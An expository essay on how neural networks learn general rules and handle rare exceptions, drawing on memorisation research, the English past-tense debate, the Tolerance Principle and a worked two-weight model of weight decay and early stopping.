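# How neural networks learn general rules and what happens to rare exceptions

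## Rules, exceptions and memorised examples

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Suppose the task is to classify photographs of birds as "flies" or "does not fly". Programmers attach the right answer, called a label, to each of a few thousand photographs, then run a procedure that adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. They want generalisation, which means correct answers on photographs outside the collection, and they can hope for it because most birds fly. A pattern like this, which lets the network predict new cases, is a rule. A photograph of a penguin labelled "does not fly" is an exception, meaning a correctly labelled example whose label differs from what the rule predicts.

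Exceptions of this sort are common. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) mentions the German word "Gift", which looks like the English word but means poison, and chess positions in which a player wins by giving up the queen. A good learner needs to apply the rule to new cases and remember the exceptions. Ordinary training does not treat rules and exceptions separately.

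### How training works

A network turns a photograph into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they start out random. A loss function scores each answer: near zero when the network gives the right label with confidence, large when it is confidently wrong. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

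average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example N) / N

The search method is gradient descent. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training often goes through the whole collection many times.

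The loss formula has no separate term for rules or exceptions. If 5 birds in 1,000 are penguins, they account for 5 of the 1,000 terms, and a network that always answers "flies" is right 99.5% of the time. To reach the lowest loss, the network must also get the five penguins right.

A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Such a network can usually interpolate, which means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the evidence that modern networks often interpolate and still do well on new cases. Classical statisticians had treated interpolation as a warning sign, because they expected a model flexible enough to fit anything to also fit noise and then do badly on new cases.

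Regularisation is the traditional way to guard against fitting noise, using a penalty or limit that favours simpler solutions. The most common form, weight decay, penalises large weights, so fitting an unusual example is only worthwhile if it reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers often limit how much the weights can change during fine-tuning, because large changes can erase what the network learned before.

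### Four cases that look alike

A bird photograph with a surprising label, or a surprising look, can be any of four things.

| Kind of case | In the bird collection | Is the label right? | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | A penguin labelled "does not fly" | Yes | Yes |
| Atypical example | A great bustard, heavy and long-legged like an ostrich, labelled "flies" | Yes | Not in this case |
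| Member of a small subpopulation | One of only three storm petrels in the collection | Yes | Depends on the group |
| Wrong label | A sparrow labelled "does not fly" | No | Only in appearance |

If a collection of bird photographs contains few penguins, each penguin is both an exception and a member of a small subpopulation, a group of similar cases within the data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes the class "bird" as a mixture of such groups, made up of many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman adds that the groups need not match any category a person would name, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs.

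Wrong labels are hard to distinguish from real exceptions. A person can tell a penguin from a mislabelled sparrow because they already know about penguins, but for a network in training, both are pictures of a bird with a label that the other birds don't predict. If the training set contains hundreds of sparrows, the others reveal the error. A singleton, an example that appears exactly once, has no similar examples to compare it with. Feldman uses this point to prove that accurate learning can require memorising rare examples, including some with wrong labels.

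D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested how well a network's confidence separates rare examples from mislabelled ones. They arranged CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, so that 20% of the images in each were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. During training they ranked the images by the probability the network gave to each image's assigned label. Under plain training, the atypical and mislabelled images sank to the same low range, and by the end the ranking no longer separated them. The team then gave the network extra information by adding randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. The atypical images rose in the ranking, while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. Adding copies of only the lowest-ranked fifth of the images kept the groups apart throughout training.

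So rare examples can be told apart from mislabelled ones, at least when the errors are random. Real labelling errors are probably harder to spot because, as Feldman notes, the mislabelled items in most benchmark collections are fairly atypical too. The distinction matters in practice because a developer wants more pictures like the rare penguin but wants the mislabelled sparrow corrected or removed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that current theory still lumps atypical and wrong examples together, so engineers sometimes filter out valid rare cases as noise.

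### Memorisation as a leave-one-out test

In everyday speech "memorised" can mean almost anything between "learned" and "copied". Feldman gave the word a precise sense for labels. Take a training procedure, a training set and one example in it, called example i. Then

memorisation of i = P(network trained on the full set gives i its label) − P(network trained without i gives i its label)

The probabilities reflect randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. In effect, researchers train many networks with the example and many without it, then compare how often each group gets the example right.

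If networks trained on the full bird collection label one particular penguin correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without that photograph do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed threshold "such as 0.5", so the penguin's label counts as memorised. For an ordinary sparrow, the figures might be 0.97 and 0.96, giving a score of 0.01, because the rule already covers it.

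The score measures how much the network depends on a single example, not whether that example breaks a rule. If one of forty penguins is removed from the collection, the network can still learn from the other thirty-nine that penguins don't fly, so the missing penguin's score may be close to zero. Penguins are still exceptions to "birds fly", but the network has learned a narrower rule about them. A mislabelled sparrow, by contrast, can score very high.

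Memorisation scores are related on average to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of new cases, but a high score does not itself mean that a model has overfitted. Feldman shows that the expected memorisation score, averaged over a training set, equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network with 100% accuracy on training data and 80% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.2. Earlier researchers defined memorisation as this gap. *SoK*, a review of the field by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), calls that usage dated, partly because an average does not show which examples a network memorised and partly because memorising certain examples improves accuracy on new ones.

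Computing the score directly from its definition would require millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated it by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not, so each run helped to estimate the scores of all the images. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. When they inspected the high-scoring images, they found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and wrong labels. Memorisation played a much smaller part on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each class.

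### Reciting text is something else

With language models, "memorisation" more often means recitation, in which the model reproduces a stretch of its training text word for word. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) also uses, splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second exactly. A stricter notion, eidetic memorisation, covers strings that can be extracted from a model even though they appear in only a handful of training documents. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups eidetic memorisation with privacy and security, and Feldman's score with generalisation.

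A model can pass one test and fail the other. *FictionalQA* reports that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. Text that looks recited, meanwhile, may not depend on the training passage. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo-3-32B to complete Python functions from one of its training collections. It completed 1.6% of them almost word for word. An earlier version, saved before training on that collection, managed 1.2%, probably because the code was predictable boilerplate or because near-identical code had appeared earlier in training. Most of the apparent copying therefore fails the leave-one-out comparison. Across four models and several collections, the team also found that 0.3% to 3.4% of functions were reproduced with the same behaviour but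 different code, and that the comparison model could not reproduce them. A word-for-word check misses these cases.

The leave-one-out sense of memorisation is the relevant one for exceptions, because it covers both whether the network gives the right answer for the penguin and whether that penguin had to be in the training data for it to do so.

### Networks can fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes it hard to argue that networks of the usual size lose exceptions because they have too few weights to store them as well as the common pattern.

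"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2017) reports an experiment in which every label on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 was replaced with a random one of the ten classes. No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one. With the training settings unchanged, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on new images, about chance level. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, and scored about 86% on new images. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small factor.

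This is less surprising given the size of the networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images as they used them, that is roughly 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

Regularisation made little difference overall. With both weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted about 91% of the random labels, although an older design, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels with weight decay. Networks trained on true labels without any regulariser still classified new images well, though somewhat less accurately than regularised ones.

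When researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels in an image training set, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as that fraction rose. Each network learned what remained of the real pattern and also memorised the arbitrary labels as exceptions to it. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) suggests that the pattern may be learned first when there is more training data. In its experiment, each training answer had a long part that followed a fixed rule and a short random part, and with larger training sets the model fitted the long part first.

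A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels has room for a few exceptions such as penguins, so capacity alone does not explain why exceptions are lost. But these networks had many more weights than examples and were trained repeatedly on the same fixed labels, so the inference may not hold for a model trained on a fact that appears only once in an enormous body of text. Capacity also does not determine which solution training will reach. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that many different models can fit the same data perfectly yet make different predictions on new cases. They argue that no theorem yet connects the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new cases, although the popular explanation is that training tends to produce the simplest model that fits.

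### Three outcomes for an exception

Cheng and Lippl built a small task in which a learner receives neighbouring pairs from a ranking (A beats B, B beats C) and one exception, a pair that contradicts the ranking. The learner then judges pairs it has not seen. They derived mathematically how a simplified model of a neural network behaves on this task. The model learned both the ranking and the exception, learned the ranking but not the exception, or learned the exception but misjudged some of the new pairs, depending on how it represented the pairs and how strongly they regularised it.

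The same three outcomes are possible for penguins. The network may store the exception, answering "does not fly" for the penguin and still answering "flies" for other birds that do. Or the rule may absorb the exception, so that the network wrongly answers "flies" for the penguin. More data does not always prevent this error. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that as the training set grew, its regularities made the network more likely to misclassify ambiguous held-out images.

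The third possibility is storage with spillover, where training on the exception changes the network's answers on other cases. Some spillover is useful, since a network that has learned from one penguin should do better on the next. It is harmful when it affects the network's answers on puffins, which are also black and white and stand upright but can fly. Accuracy on the penguins in the training set will reveal absorption but not spillover, so detecting spillover requires testing the network on puffins.

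## A rule with a list of exceptions, or one statistical learner

English past tenses pose the same problem as penguins, and researchers have argued over them for forty years. Most verbs add "-ed", and speakers readily add it to verbs they have never heard. The exceptions are few but often used. In a list of 4,253 English verbs that the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes used in 2003, 218 were irregular. Many children apply the rule to irregular verbs for a time, saying "goed" or "comed", sometimes after they have already said "came" correctly, and later stop.

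Two designs could explain how a learner handles both a rule and its exceptions. A rule-plus-list learner stores the exceptions separately and applies the rule to everything unless it finds a stored exception. A single-network learner learns both the regular "walked" and the irregular "went" by adjusting the same weights, with no separate rule or list.

### From "go" to "went"

The psychologist Steven Pinker's words-and-rules account is the best-known rule-plus-list design for language. To produce the past tense of "go", a speaker searches memory for a stored past form and finds "went", which blocks the rule of adding "-ed". For "walk", the search need not find anything, because the rule can produce "walked". A child who has heard "went", but not often enough to retrieve it reliably, says "goed" when the search fails, because nothing blocks the rule. Hearing "went" more often strengthens the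 memory until the errors stop.

Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley applied the same design outside language in 1994. Their model, RULEX (short for "rule plus exception"), describes how people learn to sort objects into categories. The learner tries simple rules, such as "large ones belong in group A", keeps one that works well enough, and memorises the objects it gets wrong. Chance affects the search, so different people end up with different rules and exceptions. The learner may also store only some of an exception's features. Someone who remembered a penguin only as "black and white, stands upright" would wrongly treat puffins as exceptions too, so a list can also produce spillover if its entries are incomplete.

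David Rumelhart and James McClelland built the classic single-network model in 1986. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe its workings in modern terms. The network could not take in words of varying length, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping windows of three sounds, with # marking the edges. "Go" becomes #go and go#, while "went" becomes #we, wen, ent and nt#. They then translated the windows into features of the sounds, such as "vowel" or "unvoiced". Each input feature x has the value 1 if the word contains it and −1 if not, and the network calculates every feature of the past tense separately:

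output feature j = 1 if (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b) > 0, otherwise −1

Here the w's are the weights leading to feature j, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. When an output feature is wrong, training adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to the right answer.

Training on the pair "go/went" therefore strengthens the connections from the features of "go" to those of "went". But "show/showed" and "row/rowed" end in the same vowel as "go", and training on them shifts some of the same weights towards keeping the vowel and adding "d". The output for "go" depends on the combined effect of all these pairs. The network produces "goed" when the regular verbs have the stronger effect, and stops once further training on "go/went" has shifted the weights enough. Nothing in the network corresponds to a rule, and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out "what the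 rules are, nor even that there are rules".

### Objections and replies

In 1988 Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long rebuttal, *On Language and Connectionism*. They argued that the network failed at the task it was built for, and that many of its failures came from its architecture. They estimated that it favoured the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. It also made some errors that children rarely make. It often gave regular verbs irregular past tenses, such as "pang" for "ping", by analogy with "sing/sang" and similar verbs.

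Other objections concerned the three-sound windows. "Slit" and "silt" have no window in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight) have the same set of windows, so the network cannot distinguish them. Yet it could easily learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does.

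Pinker and Prince also disputed the claim that the network's development matched children's. The network first produced correct irregular forms, then errors like "goed", then correct forms again. According to Kirov and Cotterell, this happened because Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones. A survey of speech addressed to children found no such shift; the ratio of regular to irregular verbs was constant.

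These are mostly faults of one small network. In a reply to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense rule in principle. They wanted to know how people learn it. In a letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that simple networks make interesting, testable predictions, but that a network general enough to compute anything explains nothing without appeal to the rules it happens to implement.

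Defenders of networks responded by building better ones. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, added a layer of units and varied how many verbs followed each pattern and how often each verb occurred. Most models of the 1990s still simplified the problem, for example by using only invented three-syllable words. In 1995, Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel tried a compromise, a network for German with a separate memory for irregular verbs. It still failed on some common verbs in its training data, including "sein" (to be).

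### What later networks changed

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the debate with an encoder–decoder, a type of network developed for machine translation. The encoder reads the verb sound by sound and turns it into numbers, which the decoder uses to produce the past tense sound by sound, so the network doesn't need three-sound windows. They trained it on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and compared it with a program by Albright and Hayes that learns explicit rules.

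| Correct past tenses | Regular, in training | Regular, new | Irregular, in training | Irregular, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| Rule learner | 99.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The low score on new irregular verbs is expected, since nobody could guess "went" from "go". The gap between the scores on training verbs and new verbs, which estimates Feldman's average memorisation score, is about 1 point for regular verbs and 69 for irregular ones. The network therefore seems to have learned the rule and memorised most of the exceptions, without a separate list. However, there were few new irregular verbs, and the few it got right were mostly predictable from related verbs in the training data, such as "retold" from "told". It gave all the others a regular ending, as in "throwed".

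Although the training data stayed the same, the network switched back and forth between the correct and regular "-ed" past tenses of individual verbs, much as some children do. It produced "clinged" as the past tense of "cling" after 5 passes through the data, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18. Kirov and Cotterell did not find one large drop in accuracy across all irregular verbs, and they did not claim that the network learns as a child does.

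Kirov and Cotterell reported that their network matched adults slightly better than the rule learner on invented verbs. The adult answers came from Albright and Hayes, who had asked people for the past tense of words such as "rife" to see how many would say "rifed" and how many "rofe". In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights. Every version learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The figures Kirov and Cotterell had reported came from a single network and were at the high end of these ranges.

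Perhaps each network should represent one person rather than the average speaker, so Corkery and colleagues pooled 50 networks. The correlation for irregular forms was still only 0.19. The older rule learner fitted best in six of eight comparisons with human answers and ratings. The pooled networks favoured an irregular form for four of the invented verbs, whereas people did so for one.

Stopping training after 10 passes improved the correlations to 0.47 and 0.50, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. Further training taught them the exceptions but made their guesses about new verbs less like people's. The rule learner has the opposite weakness. In Kirov and Cotterell's test, it never ranked an irregular form first, even for verbs it had seen.

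### How many exceptions a rule can tolerate

Neither design, as described so far, specifies how many exceptions would be too many. In 2016, the linguist Charles Yang proposed an answer, the Tolerance Principle. It assumes that a speaker checks a word against the known exceptions first and applies the rule only if none matches. Regular verbs therefore take longer to produce, because the speaker has to go through all the exceptions first. The alternative is to give up the rule and list every word individually.

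The cost of the full list depends on how often each word comes up. In ordinary language the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a speaker searches a list of N words in that order, the average number of words checked is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + … + N × 1/N) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) = N / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. So the rule saves time, roughly, as long as the exceptions number no more than N / ln N. That is about 4 exceptions among 10 words, 22 among 100 and 145 among 1,000. The tolerable share shrinks from 43% to 14% as the vocabulary grows.

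For Albright and Hayes's 4,253 verbs, the limit is about 509, well above the 218 irregular ones. For the 506 verbs that Rumelhart and McClelland used, the limit is about 81, but 98 were irregular. A learner who knew only those 506 verbs should therefore not extend "-ed" to new ones at all. On this account, a child starts saying "goed" only after learning enough regular verbs to make the rule worthwhile.

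The principle predicts that learning is all or nothing, so a rule extends fully to new cases if the number of exceptions is below the limit, and not at all if it is above. It also predicts that only the number of different words matters, not how often the learner hears each one. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes some supporting evidence from 14-month-olds who heard 16 sentences, for which the limit is 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned a word-order rule when 5 of the sentences broke it, but not when 6 did. Evidence from adults is less clear, and in some experiments repetition also matters.

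Friedman and colleagues then tested whether a small language model behaves the same way. They used BabyBERTa, which learns by predicting hidden words and was designed for child-sized amounts of text. Each training sentence consisted of three made-up words followed by the same three in a new order. The rule was ABC–BAC, and the exceptions were ABC–ACB. They trained a fresh network for each combination of training-set size and share of exceptions, going through the data either four or ten times. They then tested each network on 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words, counting how often it assigned a higher probability to the rule-following sentence than to one in an order absent from the training data, ABC–CAB.

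With four passes, the networks learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even without exceptions. With ten passes, they learned something from 2,000 sentences but nothing from 1,000. Repetition mattered, because 4,000 sentences seen ten times gave about the same accuracy as 10,000 seen four times. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased and often stayed high beyond the predicted limit of N / ln N. In the six conditions where the networks had learned, there was no significant sudden drop at that limit.

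Results were similar for a simpler rule. The networks saw strings of 16 binary digits, most of which began with 1 and the rest with 0. They needed four passes through 400 strings, or ten through 200, to do better than chance. Accuracy again declined gradually, with no significant drop at the limit.

This is fair evidence against the idea that the principle describes BabyBERTa, though the tests were not ideal for finding a threshold. In the word-order task, a network could succeed just because its training data included BAC and not the alternative order. In the digit task, a network that only tracked frequencies would favour a leading 1 whenever more than half its examples had one. The result also has little bearing on people, because Yang derived the limit from a search through a list, and there is no obvious reason for it to apply to a network that has no list to search.

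### Avoiding "Tom laughed me" without correction

Children make similar errors with whole sentences. They hear "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water", and some then say "Mom laughed the baby". Adults rarely correct such errors systematically, so children must learn that these sentences are wrong from not hearing them.

Linguists have proposed two ways that children may learn to avoid errors like "Tom laughed me". In preemption, a competing expression blocks the error, much as "went" blocks "goed". A child who keeps hearing "Tom made me laugh" where "Tom laughed me" would have meant the same thing concludes that speakers avoid the shorter form. In entrenchment, every correct use of "laugh" counts as evidence against the error, including "he laughed" and "she laughed at me". The more often the child hears the verb without ever hearing "laughed me", the less acceptable "laughed me"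 becomes.

These are hard to separate in people, because every "made me laugh" is also a use of "laugh". Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated them by editing the text that language models learned from. They trained networks of 115 million weights on about 26 million words of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. Networks trained on the full transcripts assigned a higher probability to "Tommy made Mary laugh" than to "Tommy laughed Mary".

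For each of six verbs, Wang and colleagues then made two edited collections. They removed every sentence of the "made me laugh" type from one, and the same number of sentences that used the verb in other ways from the other. "Laugh" occurred 1,781 times, 99 of them in the "made me laugh" pattern. They trained five networks on each collection, 60 in all, and measured the probability each network assigned to 100 sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" with that verb. They did not score "laughed Mary" against "made Mary laugh" because removing sentences of the second kind would directly change the probability of "made Mary laugh".

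If preemption were at work, removing the competitor should have made the error more probable. For most of the verbs, it made the error less probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned from verbs like "boil", which allow both patterns, that the two go together. Seeing "made me laugh" would then make "laughed me" more probable. To check, they compared the networks' predictions just before and after each training batch that contained a "made me laugh" sentence. The probabilities of the two patterns tended to rise and fall together.

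But when the team removed such sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, the error became more probable than in the comparison networks, though the effect was weak. So there may be some preemption at the level of the general pattern, but not much for individual verbs.

I don't think this result supports entrenchment, because both edited collections contained the verb equally often, so the experiment could not measure the effect of its overall frequency. Some of the edits were also tiny, with only 15 sentences removed for "smile". And preemption depends on knowing what a speaker meant, which a child can often see but a network trained on transcripts cannot.

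### People and models with an invented verb

A new word tests a learner's general knowledge, because the learner could not have memorised its forms. Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and language models the verb "blorked" in active sentences only, then tested them on the passive (*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*). English speakers who learn "the X blorked the Y" should be able to work out "the Y was blorked by the X" without knowing what the verb means.

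Participants dragged nouns into the blanks of a sentence and learned from feedback which nouns belonged where. In one experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a combination that fits no English verb. In another, buildings acted on vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In both experiments, people did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, while every language model did worse on the passives. When Wilson and Frank gave the models human subjects and drinks as objects, so that "blorked" resembled "sipped", some models, including BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, did as well on passive sentences as on active ones. Others, including GPT-2, still did worse on the passives.

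Wilson and Frank conclude that the models extend a verb by its similarity to known verbs, while people can also use sentence form alone. Two limitations weaken this contrast. Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of 56 people from one experiment and 22 of 62 from the other, mostly for not learning the active pattern well enough. The largest model also had 2.8 billion weights, which is small for 2026.

Larger models do well on easier tests of this kind. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models, including GPT-4, for the plurals of invented nouns in four languages. The models were about as accurate as people, and did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, for which less text is available. But the team made the nouns by changing the first consonant of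 real ones, turning "bottle" into "sottle" and "hospital" into "rospital", so a model could succeed by analogy with the real word.

A model's failure may also reflect its training data more than its design. For each of the nine grammatical patterns on which a small GPT-2 model did worst, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, replaced 1% of the training text with passages illustrating that pattern. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine. About 30 example sentences raised accuracy on one pattern from 37.2% to 72.3%.

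### Predictions that separate the two designs

Both designs produce "goed" and later stop producing it, so the error doesn't help us choose between them. Both also add "-ed" to most new verbs. Either can account for "slung" from "sling", since Pinker and Prince allowed stored irregular verbs to influence similar-sounding words. They also conceded that neither design has an advantage in explaining the order in which children learn the different groups of irregular verbs, or the rarity of errors like "hitted" on verbs that already end in "t" or "d".

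A sharp limit on exceptions would favour a list that the learner searches item by item, and the infant results point that way. A gradual decline would suggest shared weights. However, the threshold at N / ln N is specific to Yang's version, and a rule-plus-list learner that searched its memory differently might not have one there.

Albright and Hayes found that people accept "-ed" more readily on new verbs that sound like many other regular verbs. If one rule handled all regular verbs, "-ed" should come equally easily to any new verb. The finding counts against a single all-purpose rule, but it doesn't show that people manage without rules, because Albright and Hayes explain it with a program that uses many narrower rules of varying reliability.

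Spillover offers the most direct test. Adding "went" to a precise list of exceptions should not affect "show" and "row", but teaching it to a network changes weights that also help produce the past tenses of those verbs. "Pang" for "ping" is an error of this kind, and so, probably, is the excess of irregular forms that Corkery and colleagues found. A researcher can check for spillover by training a network with and without an exception and comparing its answers on similar regular verbs. Even a clear result would not resolve Prince and Pinker's dilemma, because a trained network might have developed separate routes for the rule and the exceptions within its shared weights. Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether their network had done so.

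## Why a rare case can be absorbed into the rule

Networks of the usual size have enough capacity to memorize a few exceptions, such as penguins, yet a network may still output "flies" for a penguin even after training on it many times. A model with only two weights, though far simpler than any network in use, can illustrate how this happens.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model adds a weight s for every bird and a second weight q for penguins, so its output is s for an ordinary bird and s + q for a penguin. A positive output means "flies" and a negative one means "does not fly", and the targets are +1 for ordinary birds and −1 for penguins. The model meets both targets exactly when s = 1 and q = −2, so it has enough capacity to represent both the rule and the exception.

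Let p be the penguins' share of the data and k the strength of weight decay. With squared errors, the loss is

loss = ½ [(1 − p)(s − 1)² + p(s + q + 1)² + k(s² + q²)]

The first term covers errors on other birds, the second covers errors on penguins, and the third is the penalty on large weights. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to q is zero:

p(s + q + 1) + kq = 0, so q = −p(s + 1) / (p + k)

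When p and k are both small, the other birds keep s close to 1. Substituting s = 1 gives

output for a penguin = s + q ≈ 1 − 2p / (p + k) = (k − p) / (k + p)

The sign of the output depends on whether the penguins' share of the data, p, is larger than the weight decay, k. If p is smaller than k, the output is positive and the rule absorbs the exception, no matter how long training lasts.

Suppose one in every 1,000 birds is a penguin, so p = 0.001. With weight decay k = 0.01, the output for a penguin is about +0.8, and the model wrongly predicts "flies". With k = 0.0001, the output is about −0.8, and the model has stored the exception. The result changes because weight decay penalizes storing the exception. Treating penguins exactly like other birds adds ½ × 0.001 × 2² = 0.002 to the loss. Getting them exactly right requires q = −2, which adds a penalty of ½ × k × 2². This penalty is 0.02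 when k = 0.01, ten times the loss from treating penguins like other birds, but only 0.0002 when k = 0.0001.

Either way, the model classifies every other bird correctly, so its overall accuracy differs by only 0.1 percentage points. The threshold at p = k depends on the squared-error loss, and most classifiers use a different loss. With other losses, there is still a trade-off between the penalty for a special weight and the lower error on the few examples that benefit from it.

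### Stopping too early

Without weight decay, k is zero and the lowest loss is at s = 1 and q = −2. With enough training, the network will therefore store the exception, however rare it is, though this may take a long time.

Measure training time t as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, in the downhill direction. Both weights start at zero. The other birds bring s to about 95% of its final value by t = 3. Once s is close to 1,

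rate of change of q = −p(q + 2), so q ≈ −2(1 − e^(−pt))

output for a penguin ≈ 2e^(−pt) − 1

This output changes sign when e^(−pt) = ½, at t = ln 2 / p, or about 0.69 / p. For p = 0.001, t is about 690, more than 200 times as long as the model needed to learn the rule. With a step size of 0.1, the model learns the rule in about 30 steps and first answers correctly on penguins after about 6,900.

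Meanwhile, the penguin's output rises towards +1 along with the other outputs, then slowly sinks. If a developer stops training at t = 300, the penguin's output is about +0.5, so early stopping can cause absorption even without weight decay. This mistake is easy to make because developers often stop when accuracy levels off, and here accuracy would stay at 99.9% for most of the run.

### Broad distinctions come first

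In networks with several layers, weak patterns are slow to learn for another reason. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses networks that have two layers of weights and are linear, meaning they only multiply and add. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network predicts its properties, such as "can fly". The paper uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the links between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the contrast between the canary and the salmon.

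If the weights start out very small, the time needed to learn a pattern of strength σ is about

t ≈ (τ / σ) × ln(σ / ε)

where ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength in the network and τ sets the time scale. Apart from the logarithm, a pattern half as strong takes twice as long. The delay arises because the two layers multiply each other. While both are near zero, a change in either has little effect on the output, so each pattern grows slowly at first and then quickly, and the stronger ones take off sooner.

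The network therefore learns what animals have in common before it learns to tell a bird from a fish. For a while, its prediction that a salmon can fly gets stronger, although the training data always contradicts this. The prediction fades once the network has learned to tell birds from fish. Its prediction for the penguin rises and falls in the same way.

Saxe and colleagues also proved that when inputs are equally strong and uncorrelated, a network with a single layer of weights learns all patterns at about the same time and never makes this temporary error. The two-weight model also has a single layer, but it does make the error. Its inputs don't meet the proof's conditions, because the input for q is present in only one example in 1,000, and never without the input for s. Rarity can delay the learning of an exception even in a one-layer network, and extra layers can add to the delay.

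An experiment with language models separates the order of learning from rarity. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented language. Every sentence took its words from four categories in a fixed order, apart from a filler word at one end. The categories contained smaller groups, and a word from one group could only precede words from a matching group. All the groups at a given level were equally common.

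The models learned the four broad categories first and the smallest groups last. One model that the team followed closely had learned the broad categories by about 24,000 training steps and the smallest groups by about 134,000. At 15,000 steps, another model ranked all 40 words of the correct broad category above every other word, but mixed up the groups within it. It rated some combinations that never occurred in training above others that did. So a network may at first treat a subgroup like the rest of its category even when the subgroup is not rare. But these models were extremely small, with one layer and four numbers to represent each word.

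The best-known evidence from real images comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a network for one pass through its training images from each of 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. It classified some real images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, all of them were about equally hard. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the rest. They also found that regularisation such as dropout could make networks worse at fitting noise without reducing their accuracy on new real images.

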